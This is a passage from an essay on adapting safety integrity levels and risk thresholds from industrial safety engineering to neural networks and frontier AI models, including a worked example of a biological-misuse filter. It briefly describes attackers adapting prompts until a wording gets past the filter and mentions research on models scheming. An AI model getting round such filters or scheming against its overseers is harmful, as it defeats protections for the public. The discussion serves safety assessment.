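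A neural network cannot easily use this argument. Engineers can review the code that trains it, but as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) puts it, the design of a model determines how it learns and not what it learns. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a network's inner workings well enough to make the argument. A simpler obstacle is that the argument starts from confidence that the system probably has no faults, whereas a network that gets 2% of its test images wrong is known to have them. Its developer accepts some errors and tries to show that they are rare enough, instead of repairing each fault found, as a programmer would in a safety program.

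### Statistical models for learned components

Braband and Schäbe ended their paper with a challenge to train any classifier on points in a plane that belong to two classes, and to make a safety argument whose assumptions someone can check in practice. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues used a version of this challenge from Siemens to develop a reliability model.

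They divided the plane into 250 × 250 cells. For each cell, they estimated how likely the next input was to land there and how likely the classifier was to misclassify it, then multiplied the two and summed the products. This is Pai's sum with cells in place of single inputs. The estimated probability of misclassification was 0.00489, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.00490.

The classifier's error on the test data was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. If each point were a demand on a safety function, the estimate would fall in the range for SIL 2 and the test error in the range for SIL 1. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, since small changes to an input seldom change its answer. But many cells contain no data, and for these they took the correct label from a vote among the classifier's predictions. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore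 counts as right. The narrow upper bound accounts for sampling uncertainty but not for the chance that the voted label is wrong. Photographs have far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress the images and sample a limited number of regions, which adds further assumptions.

Morikawa and Matsubara borrow a criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. A sensor's readings also vary with its surroundings, so they consider the comparison fair. The probability P that an output falls within the safe range must satisfy

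P > 1 − L / D

where L is the highest permitted PFH and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3, the specification requires P to be above 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This gives developers a definite target, but it does not make the target easier to demonstrate. By the rule of three, it would take 120 million independent measurements without a dangerous error. Fitting a normal distribution to fewer measurements brings back the problem with the left/right classifier, this time more than five standard deviations from the mean. D is also uncertain: for the detector near the robot, it could be 36,000 frames an hour or one person an hour.

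Recent work makes more limited statistical claims. *CUBICS* (2026) is a framework for collecting field data on learned components in *shadow mode*, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without influencing it. It estimates performance, with uncertainty, separately for each component and type of situation. This can show developers that a detector has performed well in daylight but has hardly any data from snow. The results serve as evidence in a wider safety argument because, according to *CUBICS*, combining everything into one statistical claim about the whole vehicle is arguably infeasible and prone to modelling errors.

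### Relying on the architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather build systems that need little trust in the learned part, with simpler components guarding it much as the supervisors in TR 5469 do. Braband and Schäbe reach nearly the same conclusion through a statistical argument. They see two ways to avoid a lengthy assessment of the AI: use it where errors harm no one, or have a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL check every dangerous decision.

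This is the strongest of the replies wherever a conventional guard is possible, but it is weak where the guard depends on perception. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which may itself require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and suggest layering guards that use different methods, with conventional ones at the bottom, and limiting each learned component to narrow operating conditions. These measures reduce how far the network must be trusted, but they don't remove the need for trust, and they again raise the question of whether the layers fail independently.

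Trains can reach a safe state by stopping, and railway engineers have long experience with SIL 4, the most demanding level. Yet *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track, a task on which lives depend.

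## Safety integrity levels and risk tiers for whole AI systems

Developers who cannot put a failure rate on a neural network can still grade how much care its development needs, as IEC 61508 already does for ordinary software. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a grade, the AI-SIL. Engineers first separate the conventional parts of a function from the parts that use AI, then assign the AI part a SIL through the usual hazard analysis. They combine this SIL with the complexity of the task, which they judge by the variety of the inputs (called entropy) and the non-determinism of the outputs. The resulting AI-SIL determines which development and verification techniques they should apply.

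For example, a network that reads a single liquid level and a network that looks for people in camera images might both serve SIL 2 functions. The camera network has the harder task, so its developers would have to do more. Unlike the grid in TR 5469, an AI-SIL accounts for both risk and difficulty. But the same grade can stand for a large risk reduction on an easy task or a small one on a hard task.

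The method also needs tables of effective techniques. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a workshop report from the ExamAI project, considers tables that list safety measures for each kind of AI at each SIL. The measures at a given SIL should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software, but the report expresses doubt that anyone can support such claims in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that the traditional tables have authority because engineers tried the methods on past projects and committees then consolidated them in standards. Safety projects with neural networks have a much shorter record to draw on.

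### What the frontier tiers grade

A hazard analysis cannot assign a SIL to a general-purpose model's function, because the model has no single function. AI companies therefore start from what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment that laboratories use depending on how dangerous their organisms are. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

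In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call these company levels a "potential analogue" of SILs. They point out that SILs usually rest on industry standards, while the company levels rest on voluntary commitments. They would like standards for each hazard the levels cover, despite what they call long-standing reservations about SILs among safety engineers.

Capability thresholds are only loosely analogous to SILs. A capability threshold describes the source of the danger, which IEC 61508 calls the equipment under control, while a SIL specifies how reliable the protection has to be. Biosafety levels resemble capability thresholds because they match containment measures to an organism without setting a permitted probability of escape.

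Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and one releases its model to the public while the other limits access to 20 vetted employees. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the public one needs much more risk reduction because far more people who want to misuse it will have access. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how capable they are and how well society has prepared. They found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was.

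The EU AI Act sorts most systems by use. A language model that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while the same model writing advertisements generally does not. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act does not define its categories by the likelihood and severity of harm. The Act requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure for acceptable risk.

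For general-purpose models, the Act adds a tier based on computing power, with obligations that have applied since August 2025. Lawmakers presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a worse proxy for risk than capability, but it is easy to measure and to forecast before training. They recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

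| Scheme | What determines the grade | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL | The risk reduction that a safety function must provide | A limit on failures and a set of development techniques |
| AI-SIL | The SIL and the complexity of the AI's task | Development and verification techniques |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Safeguards that must be in place before work or release continues |
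| EU AI Act category | Mostly what the system is for | Legal duties or a ban |
| EU compute threshold | The computing power used in training | Duties on evaluation, incidents and security |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | Permission to proceed, or a duty to reduce the risk |

### Stating the tolerable risk as a probability

The *risk threshold*, in the last row of the table, comes closest to the tolerable risk from which a SIL calculation starts. Such a threshold might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues take the idea from other industries. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable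 above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

A company could use such a limit much as an engineer uses the tolerable frequency of an overfill. It would set the limit, model the steps that lead from a capability to a disaster, and put the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. It would then choose safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit.

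Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for working this way. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a company treat cyber and biological risks equally strictly. If it set capability thresholds by intuition, it could accept far more risk in one field than in the other. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever it found is acceptable. A regulator who sets a limit on risk can also leave the choice of safeguards open while the technology is still changing.

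Their main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare and may never have happened. The necessary knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, from the OECD, reports that experts raised similar problems at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where participants from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. Some argued that frontier systems are too new, change too quickly and have too many uses for thresholds as precise as those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

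This is a fair reply to the objection about novelty. But nuclear engineers could base an estimate on counted failures of pumps, valves and other parts, and an AI company has no comparable data on the intentions of terrorists. The reply also doesn't address open-ended use. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the thresholds to cases where a single event would cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable instead. This makes the task manageable but leaves out gradual harms such as disinformation.

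Existing practice offers little help in choosing an acceptable accident frequency. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold range that depends on the industry and country. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so the choice of precedent could determine whether a safeguard needs no SIL or SIL 4. The OECD adds that precise figures can obscure how far such a choice rests on value judgements.

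Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a calculation that combines probability with severity would seem to give an infinite result. They suggest relying on ALARP, under which a developer may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But if the loss is infinite, no effort to make it less likely is disproportionate, so someone would still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability.

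The baseline is also open to argument. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes. A company could then argue that its model adds little because competitors will soon release similar ones. If all companies reason this way, each can stay below its limit while total risk keeps rising.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and should base most decisions on the capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities. Risk estimates should inform a decision but not settle it. This is reasonable while the estimates are so uncertain, but it gives up the direct link between tolerable risk and required reliability that defines a SIL.

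### A misuse filter as a safety function

Suppose a company places a filter between a chat model and the public to block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. The model is the equipment under control, and blocking those answers is the safety function. In tests, the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. This looks like a PFD of 0.01, the strict end of SIL 1.

But a popular model will receive dangerous requests so often that the hourly limits apply instead. If it receives 1,000 a day, the filter lets through 10, or about 0.42 an hour. If each of these counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is about 42,000 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet the limit, the filter could miss only about one in 4 million dangerous requests.

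Counting requests may be the wrong approach, because one person can make many. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep this probability at 1%, the filter would have to miss no more than one request in 10,000.

Independence is only a convenient assumption. Someone who repeats the same request word for word may get the same refusal 100 times, while someone who studies each refusal and adapts the next request can do much better than 63%. The rising liquid in a tank doesn't adapt to the valve in this way. Once an attacker finds a wording that works, it will probably keep working for everyone who copies it. It is then a systematic failure, and the 1% from the original test doesn't measure how often attackers will exploit it.

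A more useful unit is the campaign, meaning everything that one determined group tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable group makes an attempt once every two years and that one in 50 such groups would carry out an attack if it got the answers it wanted. Without the filter, there would be 0.01 attacks a year. If society tolerated one in 10,000 years, the required PFD per campaign would be

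PFD ≤ 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01

This is again SIL 1, but the filter now has to defeat 99% of campaigns. With a 63% chance of failure per campaign, attacks would occur 63 times as often as tolerated. If one group in two could carry out an attack, rather than one in 50, the required PFD would fall to 0.0004, which is SIL 3. Nobody has data good enough to choose between those two fractions, so the calculation cannot determine the SIL. It does show the company which quantities matter most, and the company's own 99% figure does not measure any of them.

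The filter's safe state is to refuse to answer, which seems simpler, but the filter will also refuse some harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it will turn away about 100 legitimate users for each dangerous request it stops. The company will be under pressure to loosen the filter, much as a plant operator may want to bypass a trip that keeps stopping production. Refusal also comes too late if a user has already collected the information through a series of innocent-looking questions. If the company publishes the model's weights, users can run the model without the filter, and the company can no longer put it into a safe state.

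The company can add measures that act after a dangerous answer has got through, such as reviewing conversations and alerting the authorities. Safety engineers call a function that limits the consequences of a hazardous event a *mitigation function*. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) reports that engineers have studied extensively how to assign SILs to preventive functions, but have given surprisingly little attention to mitigation functions. The SIL method therefore offers less guidance on mitigation, even within its own field.

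### What carries over without a failure rate

The company could still decide, before building the filter, how good it has to be. For example, it could require that skilled testers, given two weeks and full knowledge of how the filter works, fail in a stated share of their campaigns. This is a test result rather than a probability of catastrophe, but it ties the design to a target that the company cannot adjust after seeing the results. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced scheming by models from over 10% to under 1%. Without a target set beforehand, there is no way to tell whether that reduction is enough.

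Feakins and colleagues also criticise frontier-model safety arguments that focus on the moment of release. The safety case for an aircraft rests on decisions made throughout its development as well as on test flights without a crash. For an AI company, those decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt an architecture whose reasoning is harder to follow. The company can use a target set early to guide these choices, rather than only discovering their faults in a test just before release.

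Companies can also match the rigour of development to the severity of a failure's consequences, as IEC 61508 does when it prescribes stricter techniques at higher SILs. A filter against insults might need only routine tests, while a filter against biological weapons could require attack testing by outsiders, a review of every change and new tests after each retraining. These grades rank development effort but don't guarantee a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues see the lack of agreed standards for deriving such requirements as one of the most significant obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI.

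Independent assessment depends least on numbers. IEC 61508 requires more independence from the assessor as the SIL rises. Someone outside the project team may be enough for SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. AI companies need independent assessors at least as much as plant operators do, because uncertain estimates are easy to distort. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company facing a risk threshold has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. One of their remedies is to divide the risk estimate for a biological attack among separate assessors. One would judge how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with the remaining steps up to release.
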